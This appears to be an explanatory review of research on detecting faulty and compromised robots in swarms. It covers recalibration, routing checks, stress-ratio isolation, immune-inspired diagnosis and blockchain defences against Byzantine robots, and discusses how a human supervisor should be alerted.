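Suppose 95 per cent of the tiles are black and the sensor is right only 55 per cent of the time. About 54.5 per cent of the tiles then look black. The formula gives the correct answer of 0.95 if the robot uses the sensor's true accuracy, but 0.55 if it still assumes an accuracy of 95 per cent.

The mistaken robot can find its error if its neighbours report estimates near 0.95. The first equation is unchanged if b and f are swapped, so the robot can put the neighbours' estimate into the second formula and solve for its own accuracy. This gives the correct value, (0.545 + 0.95 − 1)/(1.9 − 1) = 0.55. The method works badly when about half the tiles are black, because a sensor of any accuracy then reports black about half the time.

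In preliminary trials, robots with correct settings sometimes made them worse by reacting to chance differences. Chin and Pinciroli therefore had each robot recalibrate only if its estimate was far from its neighbours' average relative to how much the neighbours' estimates varied.

The simulations used 20 robots, with 30 trials of each condition. When only the robots with wrong settings could recalibrate, frequent corrections removed most, and sometimes all, of the performance loss, but this requires somebody to know which robots have wrong settings. When every robot could recalibrate, the swarm still usually did better than without corrections, but the results varied more. They were clearly worse when half the robots had started with wrong settings, because a robot that adjusts to match its neighbours becomes wrong if most of them are wrong.

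The supervisor's software doesn't need to raise an alert when a robot corrects itself successfully, but it should record the correction, because recalibration doesn't repair the sensor. A camera that is right 55 per cent of the time is little better than chance. A swarm searching for one hiker also can't rely on a correct average, as robots counting tiles can. If a drone detects that its camera has been poor for an hour, the ground it covered in that time may need searching again.

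### Checking a message against a second route

Intermittent faults may disappear before anyone can inspect them. In September 2025, Oğuz and colleagues published a method that prepares for these faults and reacts when they occur in swarms that fly or drive in formation behind a leader. Robots pass position information down the formation, and most receive it from two "parents" nearer the leader. If one parent occasionally sends wrong positions, the robots below it drift out of place.

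Before any fault occurs, each robot picks a backup parent. The backup must be within radio range, closer to the leader in the network and not already one of the robot's parents. The robot looks for a candidate with a short route to the leader that avoids robots already serving many others. In simulated swarms of 20, about 90 per cent of robots with a main route of two or three hops found a backup route that was the same length or one hop longer. Every remaining robot could still find a backup after the researchers removed up to nine of the 20.

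The robot then compares what it receives by the two routes. Suppose the backup route puts a neighbour two metres away, while readings from the usual parent cluster around two and a half. The robot calculates

likelihood ratio = probability of the readings if the parent is faulty / probability of the readings if the parent agrees with the backup

The score is the logarithm of this ratio, so a high score points to a fault. The robot switches to a backup if at least half of its backup routes give scores above a threshold. This threshold is the median score plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores).

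### A status with memory

With only one threshold, the robot might switch back and forth many times. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the score runs 2, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 2, 2. The robot would declare a fault three times and a recovery three times. Oğuz and colleagues therefore use a separate recovery threshold. If the recovery threshold is 3, the robot declares a fault at the first 6 and stays on the backup through the 4s. It returns to its usual parent only when the median of its scores falls below 3, so one low score is not enough. A timer also enforces a minimum time between switches.

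Both thresholds depend on the data. The recovery threshold lies a set fraction of the way from the lowest recent score to the highest, so one very high score could push it above the detection threshold. Only the timer would then stop the status from flickering. A designer who used this method for a display would have to check for that, or always set the recovery threshold below the detection threshold.

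The method works best when faults are frequent. With one faulty parent, it detected about 22 per cent of faults when they had a one per cent chance of occurring, and about 90 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. The false positive rate fell as faults became more frequent. With little radio noise, it was 33 per cent when faults were rarest and dropped below ten per cent only once their chance reached about 35 per cent. Such high rates are tolerable for a robot, because switching to a good backup does little harm, but they would be too high for a person supervising hundreds of robots.

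A larger simulation used 200 robots and a ten per cent chance of a fault each second. Without the method, almost every robot had lost its place in the formation within 25 seconds. With it, nearly all kept their places until the researchers raised the chance of a fault to 35 per cent for 20 seconds. About half the swarm had dropped out by the end of those 20 seconds, and just over 30 robots remained in formation at the end of the run. The simulations cover only faults that shift a position by a constant amount, and they assume the leader and at least one route are free of faults.

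The same two thresholds and timer could combine a series of lapses into one lasting status for the supervisor, such as "Drone 23: position unreliable since 14:05, four lapses, using backup." The count matters because the current reading may look normal whenever the supervisor checks. It would also help a technician, who may find nothing wrong when testing the drone. The software could alert the supervisor only when a drone's lapses become more frequent or it runs out of good backups. A steady display would be slower to update, so a drone may have recovered some time before its status changes.

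### Separating the source from its victims

When a fault spreads, the robot where it began is the source, and the healthy robots whose performance suffers are victims. For example, a drone with a bad position estimate might force its neighbours to keep swerving. All of them would then perform badly, and a detector that measured only performance could report the whole group as faulty.

Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, gives each robot two running totals, which the paper likens to hormones. Internal stress rises as the robot's own performance falls. External stress is what it absorbs from the stress signals of up to six neighbours, with nearer ones counting for more. The robot then calculates

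r = internal / (internal + external)

A source should have a ratio near 1 and a victim a ratio near 0. The robot isolates itself if its total stress exceeds a threshold that depends on r:

| Ratio r | Likely role | Isolates itself above a total stress of |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.6 | Source | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Unclear | 0.35 |
| 0.4 or less | Victim | 0.45 |

A source with internal stress of 0.32 and external stress of 0.06 has a total of 0.38 and a ratio of 0.84, so its threshold is 0.30 and it isolates itself. A nearby victim with internal stress of 0.10 and external stress of 0.28 has the same total, but its ratio is 0.26, so its threshold is 0.45 and it keeps working. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would have removed both.

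If the victim's external stress rises to 0.40, its total stress reaches 0.50 and it isolates itself too. It can rejoin once its total has stayed below 0.25 for three time steps of 0.1 seconds each. If the source has gone and the victim's internal stress stays at 0.10, the victim's external stress decays fast enough for it to rejoin after 1.2 seconds. The source stays isolated because it keeps producing internal stress.

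The rule has to act early because internal stress measures lost performance whatever the cause. By Cui's formula, a robot that has lost 20 per cent of its performance for a few seconds has internal stress of about 0.65. The simulation caps total stress at 1, so the ratio of internal to total stress is then at least 0.65, and even a robot that did not start the fault looks like a source.

In the main simulations, each faulty robot declined for about a second before it began to harm others, which gave the method time to act. When Cui removed this delay in a swarm of 60, precision fell from 95 to 57 per cent. That test used only three random seeds (sets of starting conditions).

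### How much the ratio helps

The main study simulated swarms of 30 to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, with ten seeds for each size. It compared the ratio method with a self-check, in which a robot isolates itself after losing more than 20 per cent of its performance, and with a vote among neighbours. Task completion is the average performance across the swarm. With 120 robots, the results were:

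| Method | Task completion | Precision | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress ratio | 72% | 90% | 1.8 s |
| Self-check | 21% | 32% | 6.6 s |
| Vote among neighbours | 2% | 28% | 6.3 s |
| No detection | 13% | – | – |

Voting was worse than doing nothing because it removed so many victims. Its precision was barely above the 25 per cent expected from isolating robots at random.

The comparison overstates what the ratio contributes. Internal stress alone can trigger isolation after a performance loss of about 12 per cent, whereas the self-check requires a loss of 20 per cent, so the stress method is also more sensitive. In a separate test with five seeds and 30 per cent of robots faulty, Cui replaced the three thresholds with a fixed one of 0.35, and task completion fell only from 66 to 59 per cent. The ratio had a larger effect on false alarms, which is the more important result for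 a supervisor. Without it, the method wrongly isolated 16 per cent of healthy robots, up from six per cent.

The packet-loss test supports the same conclusion. Cui blocked a growing share of radio messages among 120 robots, 30 per cent of them faulty. The paper gives the number of seeds as ten in some places and three in another. Performance changed little until half the messages were lost, and fell steeply once losses passed 70 per cent. With no messages at all, robots could use only their internal stress. Task completion was still 50 per cent, down from 67, but precision fell from 91 to 60 per cent and the number of wrongly isolated robots rose from about four to 18 per run. A supervisor should therefore trust the labels "source" and "victim" less when the radio network is poor.

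Two of the studies used a single seed, so their results are only illustrative. One varied the severity of the faults. The other simulated 60 robots, half of them faulty, for 30 seconds, and the method isolated all 30 faulty robots and two healthy ones. It made its first detection after 1.2 seconds. All the simulations used perfect sensors and an arena without obstacles, and Cui set the thresholds by hand.

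The supervisor could receive one alert for each source, with its victims listed underneath: "Drone 41 has isolated itself. Six neighbours were affected and are recovering." This is more precise than merging alerts from drones that are close together. A robot can tell from the ratio that its stress came from outside, but not which neighbour caused it, so it would also need to record the largest contributor. It already calculates how much stress it absorbs from each neighbour. If a victim failed to recover after the source had gone, the software should give it a separate alert, since it may have been faulty all along.

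## Tests on physical robots

Cui's simulated robots had perfect sensors. Physical robots receive messages late, run down their batteries and drive slightly crooked even when healthy, and a detector has to distinguish these effects from faults. Tarapore and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most studies of fault detection in swarms had used only simulation. Most of the studies with physical robots have used ten or fewer.

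### Flashing in step

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, made robots flash in unison, as some species of firefly do, so that a dead robot would stand out. Each robot lights its LEDs at regular intervals and shifts its timing whenever it sees a neighbour flash.

In the standard mathematical model of fireflies, each firefly has an internal count that rises steadily. When the count is full, the firefly flashes and the count restarts from zero. Every flash nearby raises the count a little. If a robot following this model has a count of 95 per cent when its neighbour flashes, and a flash adds ten per cent, the robot flashes at once and the two are then in step.

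The robots flash together, so each one treats any neighbour that stays dark during a flash as failed. A working robot can then repair the failed one or take over its job. Bjerknes and Winfield also mention physically removing the failed robot as an option.

The researchers tested the method in simulation and on real robots called s-bots. Millard shows a group of ten s-bots flashing. Christensen reports in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* that the working robots detected failed ones correctly and promptly. With simulated repairs, the swarm also survived fairly high failure rates.

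The time to detect a failure depends on how often the robots flash and how many missed flashes count as a failure. Suppose 500 robots flash every two seconds, and one neighbour watches each robot and misses one flash in 100. If a single missed flash raised an alert, the supervisor would get 9,000 false alerts an hour. If an alert required three misses in a row, there would be about one false alert an hour, and the swarm would still detect a dead robot within about six seconds. There would be more false alerts if a tree blocked a neighbour's view.

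### Why a partial failure escapes

In the firefly method, a robot whose motors have died keeps flashing in time with the others, so they treat it as healthy. Flashing requires only power, a working computer and a working lamp. Millard, Timmis and Winfield, in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, therefore object that the method covers only complete failures, which do the swarm relatively little harm. The e-pucks that held back their swarm the longest had dead motors but still sent infrared signals, so the firefly method would probably have missed them.

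A serious fault directly stops a robot's light from flashing. For lesser faults, Christensen proposed that the robot could stop flashing on purpose, which works only if the robot detects the fault in itself.

Christensen trained neural networks so that robots could detect their own faults. The training data came from the sensors of real robots doing three tasks, both in normal operation and after the researchers had introduced a fault. A single network could learn to recognise several faults in sensors and motors. Christensen also trained a network that let one robot detect faults in another.

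If robots use both methods, a dark robot may be dead, or it may have switched off its own light because of a bad sensor. Its neighbours can respond to both in the same way, but a supervisor needs to know whether the drone can fly home or someone must fetch it. A robot that can still transmit should therefore also send its reason for going dark. A compromised drone could evade both methods by continuing to flash.

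### Outlier detection on seven robots

In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore and colleagues tested outlier detection on seven mobile robots in three standard swarm tasks, with several types of sensor and motor faults. The robots reliably detected faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during the run. The method's main attraction is that it can cope with such changes.

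Carminati and colleagues cite the test as showing that the approach is feasible on a physical swarm, which seems the right way to read it. The test can't show how much accuracy the method loses outside simulation, because it used seven robots and the earlier simulations used 20. Any difference in accuracy could come from the hardware or from the smaller swarm. In a swarm of seven, a robot can see at most six others, so two robots with the same fault could make up a third of those it sees.

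A swarm of seven is also too small to measure rare false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector stays within the supervisor's limit of one false alarm in 4,000 tests, a researcher would need about 12,000 independent tests on healthy robots with no false alarms. At one test per robot per minute, seven robots would take nearly 29 hours to finish them.

### Comparing a robot with a simulation of itself

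Millard and colleagues proposed using a robot's own control software to predict what it should do. Each robot would carry a copy of the others' software and a simple simulator. It would place simulated neighbours where it saw the real ones, run the simulation faster than real time and check whether the real robots ended up in the predicted places.

Millard and colleagues first tested a single e-puck, tracked by motion-capture cameras, in a round arena 80 centimetres across. The fault was a slow left wheel, which made the robot veer gently to the left. They recorded 15 runs of 20 seconds with normal wheels and 15 with the slow one, all from the same starting position. They also simulated the healthy robot 100 times and averaged its predicted positions. They classed the real robot as faulty if it was too far from that average.

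At first, the healthy and faulty robots were in almost the same place, so the method detected nothing. After seven seconds, it detected the slow wheel in every run. At about nine seconds, the healthy robot sensed the wall and turned away. The simulator modelled the infrared sensors too crudely to predict the turn well, and the method soon began to report healthy robots as faulty.

Researchers call such differences between simulation and reality the reality gap. Restarting the simulation from the robot's true position removes the accumulated error, but it also removes the evidence of a mild fault. Eight seconds between restarts was long enough to detect the fault in this wheel. A milder fault would need a longer interval, and the prediction would become less accurate over that time.

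This approach could avoid a false alert about the two relay drones in the hiker search. Their software makes them hover, so the simulated drones would hover too. It could also detect a fault that most of the swarm shares, because it doesn't use the majority's behavior to define what is normal. However, the simulator would have to predict the effect of wind, or every drone might look faulty in a gust.

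### Diagnosing a fault from memory

None of these methods shows the supervisor what has broken. *Towards Fault Diagnosis in Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2017) proposed comparing what a robot reports about itself with what others observe. Either account alone can mislead. A robot whose software has frozen may send a false report. An observer may be unable to distinguish frozen software from a failed sensor, because both can make the robot ignore its neighbours.

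The 2018 study by O'Keeffe and colleagues, which was entirely simulated, used this comparison in a system that learns from past faults. A neighbour makes 29 observations of a robot and suspects a fault if the two accounts differ in at least 26 of them. It then tests the robot, starting with the most disabling faults. The tests check whether the robot responds to messages, whether it can detect the neighbour beside it, and whether it can turn on each wheel and drive straight. The neighbour diagnoses the fault from the first test the robot fails.

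The system then simulates a repair, such as a new motor, and the neighbour watches the robot again. If the two accounts match, the neighbour stores the original observations as the signature of that fault and shares them with the rest of the swarm. The next time a robot behaves similarly, the swarm can skip the tests and use the repair that worked before.

To compare two signatures, the system calculates their correlation. For yes-or-no answers, this is

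r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of answers that are yes in both signatures, d is the number that are no in both, and b and c count the answers that are yes in only the first or only the second. Identical signatures score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The system accepts a match above 0.56.

In the simplified example below, each signature covers a single moment. The robot and its neighbour each check five things about the robot: whether another robot is in range, whether one is very close, whether the robot is near full speed, whether it is moving at all and whether it is turning.

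| Fault | Robot's answers | Neighbour's answers | Correlation with stored fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: one dead motor | 10110 | 10011 | – |
| New: one dead motor, robot barely moving | 10110 | 10001 | 0.82 |
| New: all sensors dead | 00110 | 10110 | 0.41 |

The second dead motor matches the first, so the system would replace the motor without further tests. The dead sensors don't match, so the system would have to run the tests on that robot.

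In simulated swarms of 10 to 160 robots, the system correctly diagnosed 68 to 76 per cent of faults from memory. Three to five per cent of its attempts to diagnose from memory failed. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the swarm can't recognise a fault it has never encountered. When O'Keeffe and colleagues gave the robots the memory from an earlier run, they diagnosed 93 per cent of faults from memory, even though only the new arena had obstacles. An operator could therefore load a library of known faults before a mission.

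### From simulation to five real robots

In *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2019) tested the system on five Psi-Swarms, two-wheeled robots about 11 centimetres across. The robots drove around a small arena avoiding one another while O'Keeffe introduced three types of fault: a loss of power, a complete sensor failure and a dead motor. Each run lasted until the system had dealt with 15 faults, or 25 in one test, and O'Keeffe ran each setting ten times.

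| Test | Faults diagnosed from memory | Failed attempts from memory | Robots shut down as unrepairable, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 robots | 68% | 4% | 0 |
| Physical robots, same settings | 27% | 41% | 1.5 |
| 58 observations instead of 29 | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 87 observations | 53% | 15% | 0.5 |
| 58 observations, 25 faults per run | 60% | 14% | 1 |
| 58 observations, match accepted above 0.42 | 63% | 19% | 0 |

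The main cause of the initial drop was the delay in sending instructions to the robots over Bluetooth. After a simulated repair, a robot had to show that it could drive properly, but it often couldn't get up to speed and stay there before the 29 observations ended. The system then treated a successful repair as a failure. Doubling the number of observations solved most of this problem.

The camera system caused another delay. A robot reported a turn almost immediately, but the tracking software often registered it only after the robot had straightened out. During short turns, even a healthy robot's reports therefore disagreed with the tracking data. O'Keeffe did not examine false positives, so the thesis doesn't show how often this would have sent the supervisor a false alert.

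O'Keeffe points out that the 63 per cent of faults diagnosed from memory on the physical robots is 93 per cent of the simulated result. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because the limit was about 80 per cent in both tests. The first fault of each type cannot be diagnosed from memory, and there were six types among about 30 faults in simulation and three among 15 on the physical robots. But the physical robots had fewer types of fault to tell apart, and the looser matching that achieved 63 per cent also made nearly one attempt in five fail. A supervisor might prefer the stricter setting, which diagnosed only half the faults from memory but failed in one attempt in ten.

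These results come from the 2019 thesis. *Hardware Validation of Adaptive Fault Diagnosis in Swarm Robots* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023) reports a separate validation on physical robots.

### Artificial faults and outside cameras

O'Keeffe used a Bluetooth command to change a healthy robot's program so that it behaved as if a motor had died. Millard and colleagues likewise slowed the left wheel by changing the e-puck's software. This is a sensible way to run repeatable tests, but the faults begin at a known moment and affect a single part, unlike the gradual wear that *Anticipating Degradation* addresses.

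The Psi-Swarms did develop a natural fault. After 15 to 20 minutes, as their batteries ran down, they sent and received commands less reliably. O'Keeffe kept the runs short because of the limited power. A supervisor in the field would need to know about such a fault. The fault was gradual, it affected the communication that diagnosis depends on, and it could affect every robot at about the same time, so comparing robots might not reveal it.

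The robots also relied on external tracking, which a swarm in a wooded valley would not have. The Psi-Swarms had no sensor for measuring the distance and direction of their neighbours, so an overhead camera tracked a tag on each robot, and software passed on only what a robot within range could have sensed. The e-puck relied on motion capture. These experiments therefore tested how well the software interpreted observations, but not whether the robots could make them. Drones could share their satellite positions instead, but then the data used to check the drone with the drifting sensor would come from that drone itself.

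Detection also takes time. The slow wheel took seven or eight seconds to show up. The Psi-Swarm system updated its features about 1.5 times a second, so if it made one observation per update, 58 observations would take about 39 seconds. In the 2018 simulations, a swarm of ten typically took about 44 seconds to detect a fault. Such delays would be acceptable if a drone only needed a new motor, but too long if it were about to fall on a crowd.

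### Testing a robot before alerting the supervisor

The physical tests make it plausible that a small swarm can identify which robot has a clear, sudden fault. O'Keeffe's experiments suggest that it can also distinguish between a few broad causes. The alert should show how the swarm reached its diagnosis, because this affects what the supervisor should do. If the alert reads "Drone 41: probable motor fault, similar to two earlier cases", the supervisor has reason to bring a spare motor, but "Drone 41: failed the motor test" would be a better reason to fit it.

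The diagnostic tests could also reduce the number of alerts. In O'Keeffe's system, a robot that passes every test goes back to work, and the swarm treats the suspected fault as a false positive. In the example with 500 robots, the detector flags 34.5 robots an hour, of which 30 are healthy. A series of tests took about 18 seconds in simulation, so testing every flagged robot would occupy pairs of robots for a total of about ten minutes an hour, plus travelling time. If healthy robots nearly always passed, the supervisor would receive only a few alerts an hour. Researchers would first have to measure how often healthy robots fail the tests, particularly when messages arrive late.

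Some robots would still need a person's help after a correct diagnosis. In O'Keeffe's simulations, the only robots that the system could not return to work were stuck in a corner or against a wall or object. In some cases, the swarm had correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault, but the robot still couldn't move, so the system treated the fault as unresolved and shut the robot down. If a supervisor sees that a drone still isn't moving after its motor was replaced, they should check whether it is caught on something, such as a tree, before ordering another motor.

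## Experiments with compromised robots

A compromised drone could fly its search pattern correctly while reporting a hiker who is not there, so a detector that looks for unusual movement would miss it. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* points out that Byzantine robots can disrupt what the others do, so adding spare robots is not enough. In the search for the missing hiker, ten drones that repeatedly send false reports could mislead the other 90. Extra robots help only if the honest ones can outvote the rest, and the number needed depends on how the swarm combines its reports.

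### How a few false votes change the answer

Researchers often study compromised robots in swarms that drive over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on which colour covers more of it. Suppose 20 robots cross a floor that is 66 per cent white. If five of them always report 0 per cent white and the other 15 report the correct figure, the average is 49.5 per cent, and the swarm wrongly concludes that most of the floor is black.

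A single false robot can corrupt the result if the robots measure the floor once and then reach agreement by repeated averaging. In each round, every honest robot adopts the average of all 20 values, while the false robot stays at zero. The honest robots' value drops by a twentieth each time, to 62.7 per cent after one round and 48.5 per cent after six, and keeps falling towards zero. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, note that one robot holding a constant value draws all the others to it under the usual averaging method.

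Byzantine robots can also mislead a swarm that decides by voting. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, simulated 20 robots on a floor that was 66 per cent white. Each robot held an opinion about whether white or black was more common, measured how much of that colour it saw, and broadcast its opinion for longer if it saw more. It then adopted the opinion of a random neighbour or of the local majority. An honest robot that favoured white broadcast for 6.6 seconds on average. Byzantine robots always voted black and reported seeing only black, so they broadcast for ten seconds. With only a few Byzantine robots in the swarm, the honest robots agreed on the right colour less often than they would have by chance.

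The researchers then moved the voting to a shared record that assigned each robot its next opinion and blacklisted any robot that voted for a different colour. This kept the results better than chance for almost every number of Byzantine robots up to nine, and the record never blacklisted an honest robot. However, it checked only whether robots voted as assigned, not whether their data were true. Under another voting rule, a robot changed its opinion only if a neighbour claimed stronger evidence. The Byzantine robots claimed perfect evidence, so the record never assigned them white and never blacklisted them.

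### Discarding extreme values

The best-known defence for averaging is the Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of Byzantine robots the swarm should tolerate. Of the values it receives, each robot discards up to F of the highest that are above its own value and up to F of the lowest that are below it, then averages the rest with its own.

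Suppose a robot's own estimate is 66 per cent, and its seven neighbours report 0, 0, 64, 65, 66, 67 and 68. With F set at 2, it discards both zeros and the two highest values, and its new estimate is 65.3. With F set at 1, it keeps one of the zeros, and the estimate drops to 54.7. The designer therefore needs a good idea of how many robots an attacker might control.

A high F is safer but requires a dense network. A robot may discard 2F values, so it needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours to be sure of having one left. To tolerate ten compromised drones, every drone would need 21 neighbours within radio range, which is difficult to achieve in a swarm spread across a wooded valley. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) adds that large teams may not have such a network, and that checking whether they do is very hard computationally. *Distributed Resilience-Aware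 Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) also reports that this check is hard to compute.

Another drawback, which matters more for a search, is that at least F + 1 honest robots have to measure something independently before the swarm's consensus changes (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023, *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*). If only one drone finds the hiker, its neighbours would discard its report as an extreme value.

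W-MSR also fails if one robot can pose as several (a Sybil attack). *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes a test on physical robots in which five honest robots had to agree on a direction of travel. Three malicious robots each invented two extra identities, giving them nine identities in total. Without a defence, the honest robots adopted the malicious heading and crashed. An earlier method that scores each sender's trustworthiness also ended up close to that heading, because it trusted the false messages at first. The new method excluded all the false messages, and the honest robots settled on a direction within the range of their own starting headings. This result is encouraging because the honest robots were outnumbered, though five robots are a very small swarm.

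### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made robots pay to report. The robots maintain a blockchain, a record that every robot copies and no single robot can rewrite. A smart contract, which is a program stored in the blockchain, handles the payments.

A robot stakes 40 tokens on each estimate it sends. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it rejects those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the others. Robots with accepted estimates get their stakes back and split the stakes from the rejected ones. If the contract rejects three estimates out of 16, three robots lose 40 tokens each and the other 13 gain about nine each.

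Every robot also gets a basic income so that it can start reporting. The contract pays each robot 20 tokens at the first, second, fourth and eighth blocks of the record, and so on, with the gap doubling each time. The robots add at most one block every 15 seconds, so each robot receives at most 12 payments in ten hours. A robot with no other income could afford six reports in that time.

The researchers tested this on up to 24 physical robots, which had to estimate how much of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25 per cent, but up to nine Byzantine robots always reported zero. Even with nine such robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas simple averaging would be off by about nine points. In simulations of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots were Byzantine.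 If attackers control more than half the robots, the record is no longer trustworthy.

A robot can run out of tokens without having been attacked. Strobel and colleagues explain that a robot might report zero because its wheels are spinning on a black tile or because a loose screw has left its floor sensor at the wrong height. In one simulated run, two of the 18 honest robots earned far less than the others because they had sent poor early estimates based on only a few readings. A supervisor could reasonably treat a low balance as a reason to check a robot, but not as proof that someone has hacked it.

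The method also suits questions that many robots can answer, such as the colour of a floor, but perhaps only one robot will see the hiker. Cerri (2023), in *Reputation management in open robot swarms through crypto-economy*, warns that robots which accept only reports similar to earlier ones can reject good information that no other robot has confirmed, while colluding robots can confirm one another's false reports. Cerri instead has robots judge a source by the tokens it has earned across the whole swarm, and tested this approach in simulated foraging.

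### Accusations and blocklists

Wardega and colleagues let robots accuse one another. In their main simulation, robots follow a moving target and share sightings of it. A robot makes an accusation if it is close enough to a reported position to see the target but does not see it, or if another robot's successive reports would require the target to move impossibly fast. The other robots pass the accusation on until it reaches the whole swarm.

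A compromised robot can also make accusations, so the method doesn't treat every accusation as true. If honest robots never accuse each other by mistake, at least one of the two robots in any accusation must be Byzantine. Each robot therefore pairs accusers with robots they accused, forming as many pairs as possible without using any robot twice, and ignores the sightings of both robots in every pair. A compromised robot can accuse every other robot, but it can appear in only one pair, so it can cause the sightings of at most one honest robot to be ignored.

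The paper illustrates this with seven robots, two of them Byzantine. The Byzantine robots report the target at two false locations. Two healthy robots go to these locations, find nothing and make accusations. A third healthy robot, which can see the real target, accuses both Byzantine robots. The pairing blocks the two Byzantine robots and two healthy ones, including the only robot that has seen the target. That robot still moves and forwards messages, but the others ignore its sightings. The same could easily happen in the hiker search, because the drone that has found the hiker has the best evidence against false sightings and is likely to make accusations.

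With 200 healthy and 100 Byzantine robots, every healthy robot blocked all the Byzantine ones within about 400 time steps and then tracked the target almost without error. W-MSR did badly in the same test. With F set to 100, news of the target's movements could not spread, and with F set to 15, only part of the swarm followed the target and the false reports kept their influence. The blocklist also worked when 45 Byzantine robots sent false times to 100 healthy ones, and when 50 sent false positions to 120. It requires less of the network than W-MSR, and one unblocked witness is enough to update the swarm.

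The blocklist would be a poor list of suspects for a supervisor because, although at least half the robots on it are Byzantine, the rest may be healthy. For example, 100 attackers could put 100 healthy robots on the list. This limit holds only if honest robots never make false accusations, but a drone could fly over a hiker hidden by trees, see nothing and accuse a drone that had correctly reported the hiker. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work. They also assume that a central authority has issued every robot's identity, which rules out Sybil attacks.

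### Voting robots out

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated "smart" Byzantine robots that used their knowledge of the token economy's filter to evade it. The filter accepted reports within ten percentage points of the swarm's current estimate, so these robots reported about nine points below the estimate and gradually lowered it. The filter also failed when half of an eight-robot swarm was Byzantine from the start. Once the estimate was wrong, the filter rejected honest newcomers as outliers.

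In their alternative, published in November 2026, the robots vote one another out. About every eight minutes, each robot submits a list of suspects, using its own private method so that attackers cannot learn the threshold. The swarm removes any robot named on at least half of the lists. Byzantine robots also vote, and they name the honest robots whose estimates are closest to the average. To limit this, a new robot must contribute a set number of valid estimates before it can vote.

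That waiting period made a large difference. In one experiment, 12 honest robots faced Byzantine newcomers, and two more arrived every time the swarm removed a robot. If newcomers could vote after contributing one valid estimate, they voted out honest robots and took over. The blockchain could then stall, which stopped further removals. If newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates, Byzantine robots still made up as much as 80 per cent of the swarm at one point, but their share fell below a third once new ones stopped arriving.

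Even with the longer wait, the swarm removed many honest robots when half the newcomers were honest and half Byzantine. The detection rule was meant to catch robots that sent nearly identical estimates, since these might be colluding, but honest robots also send similar estimates as they approach the right answer. Zakir and colleagues simulated each setting ten times. They also tested each of four settings once with physical robots, starting from a swarm of eight, and the number of robots changed in broadly the same way as in the simulations.

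### Trusting a neighbour less

A swarm can also reduce a robot's influence without excluding it. In *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* (2019), Liu, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called Trust-R for simulated motor trouble, sensor failure and wind. In each case, a robot that shares wrong information can split the swarm or send it in the wrong direction. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), which develops the method further, explains that each robot estimates how trustworthy its neighbours are and gives more weight to information from those it trusts.

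Suppose a drone averages the headings of five neighbours, one of which is 50 degrees off course. With equal weights, the average is 10 degrees off. If the stray neighbour has a tenth of the weight of each of the others, the error is about 1 degree.

This suits a healthy drone in a gust, which can regain its influence when the wind drops. It offers less assurance against an attacker, because none of the three problems involves a robot trying to deceive the others, and a robot that sent only slightly wrong headings might keep most of its trust.

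### What the supervisor should see

According to Cui, a swarm that isolates robots quickly may remove healthy ones, while a more cautious swarm lets the harm spread. A human supervisor could help with some of these decisions, but none of the experiments above tested this. The choice between excluding a robot silently, notifying the supervisor afterwards and asking the supervisor to confirm first is therefore based on argument rather than experimental evidence.

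Speed is the main reason to exclude robots without human approval. In the averaging example, one false robot reversed the answer in six rounds. If the supervisor already gets nine alerts an hour and each takes five minutes, a request for approval would wait about 15 minutes on average. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), written by the researchers themselves, presents the ability to exclude robots "without human intervention" as an advantage. Security is another reason to keep individual accusations off the display, because one compromised drone could accuse the other 99, and if each accusation raised an alert, the attacker could overwhelm the supervisor at any time.

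The supervisor still needs to know about compromised drones, because a drone that the others ignore remains in the air, possibly under an attacker's control. With a blocklist, each compromised drone can also make the swarm lose a healthy drone's sightings. Five compromised drones could therefore use up all ten spares in the hiker search while the rest of the swarm kept flying normally.

For most exclusions, the best trade-off is probably to ignore the drone's reports immediately and tell the supervisor afterwards. A mistake then does limited damage, provided the drone keeps flying and the software stores its reports instead of deleting them. A single alert could read "Drone 77: reports ignored since 14:20, contradicted by three drones. Its search area needs checking again." The supervisor should also be able to see which drones made the accusations, in case those are the faulty or compromised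 ones. A blockchain would help, because it records who sent each message and the supervisor can recover the whole record from any one robot.

Human confirmation makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as ordering a drone to land in the forest or permanently cancelling its identity. It also makes sense before the swarm excludes one of the two drones relaying messages over the ridge, or after a sudden run of exclusions, which could mean that compromised drones are voting out healthy ones. Zakir and colleagues suggest that people decide in advance which actions need a human co-signature and when to pause the swarm or review a case by hand. They also suggest delaying changes to the voting rules so that a supervisor has time to reject malicious ones. They have not tested these safeguards.

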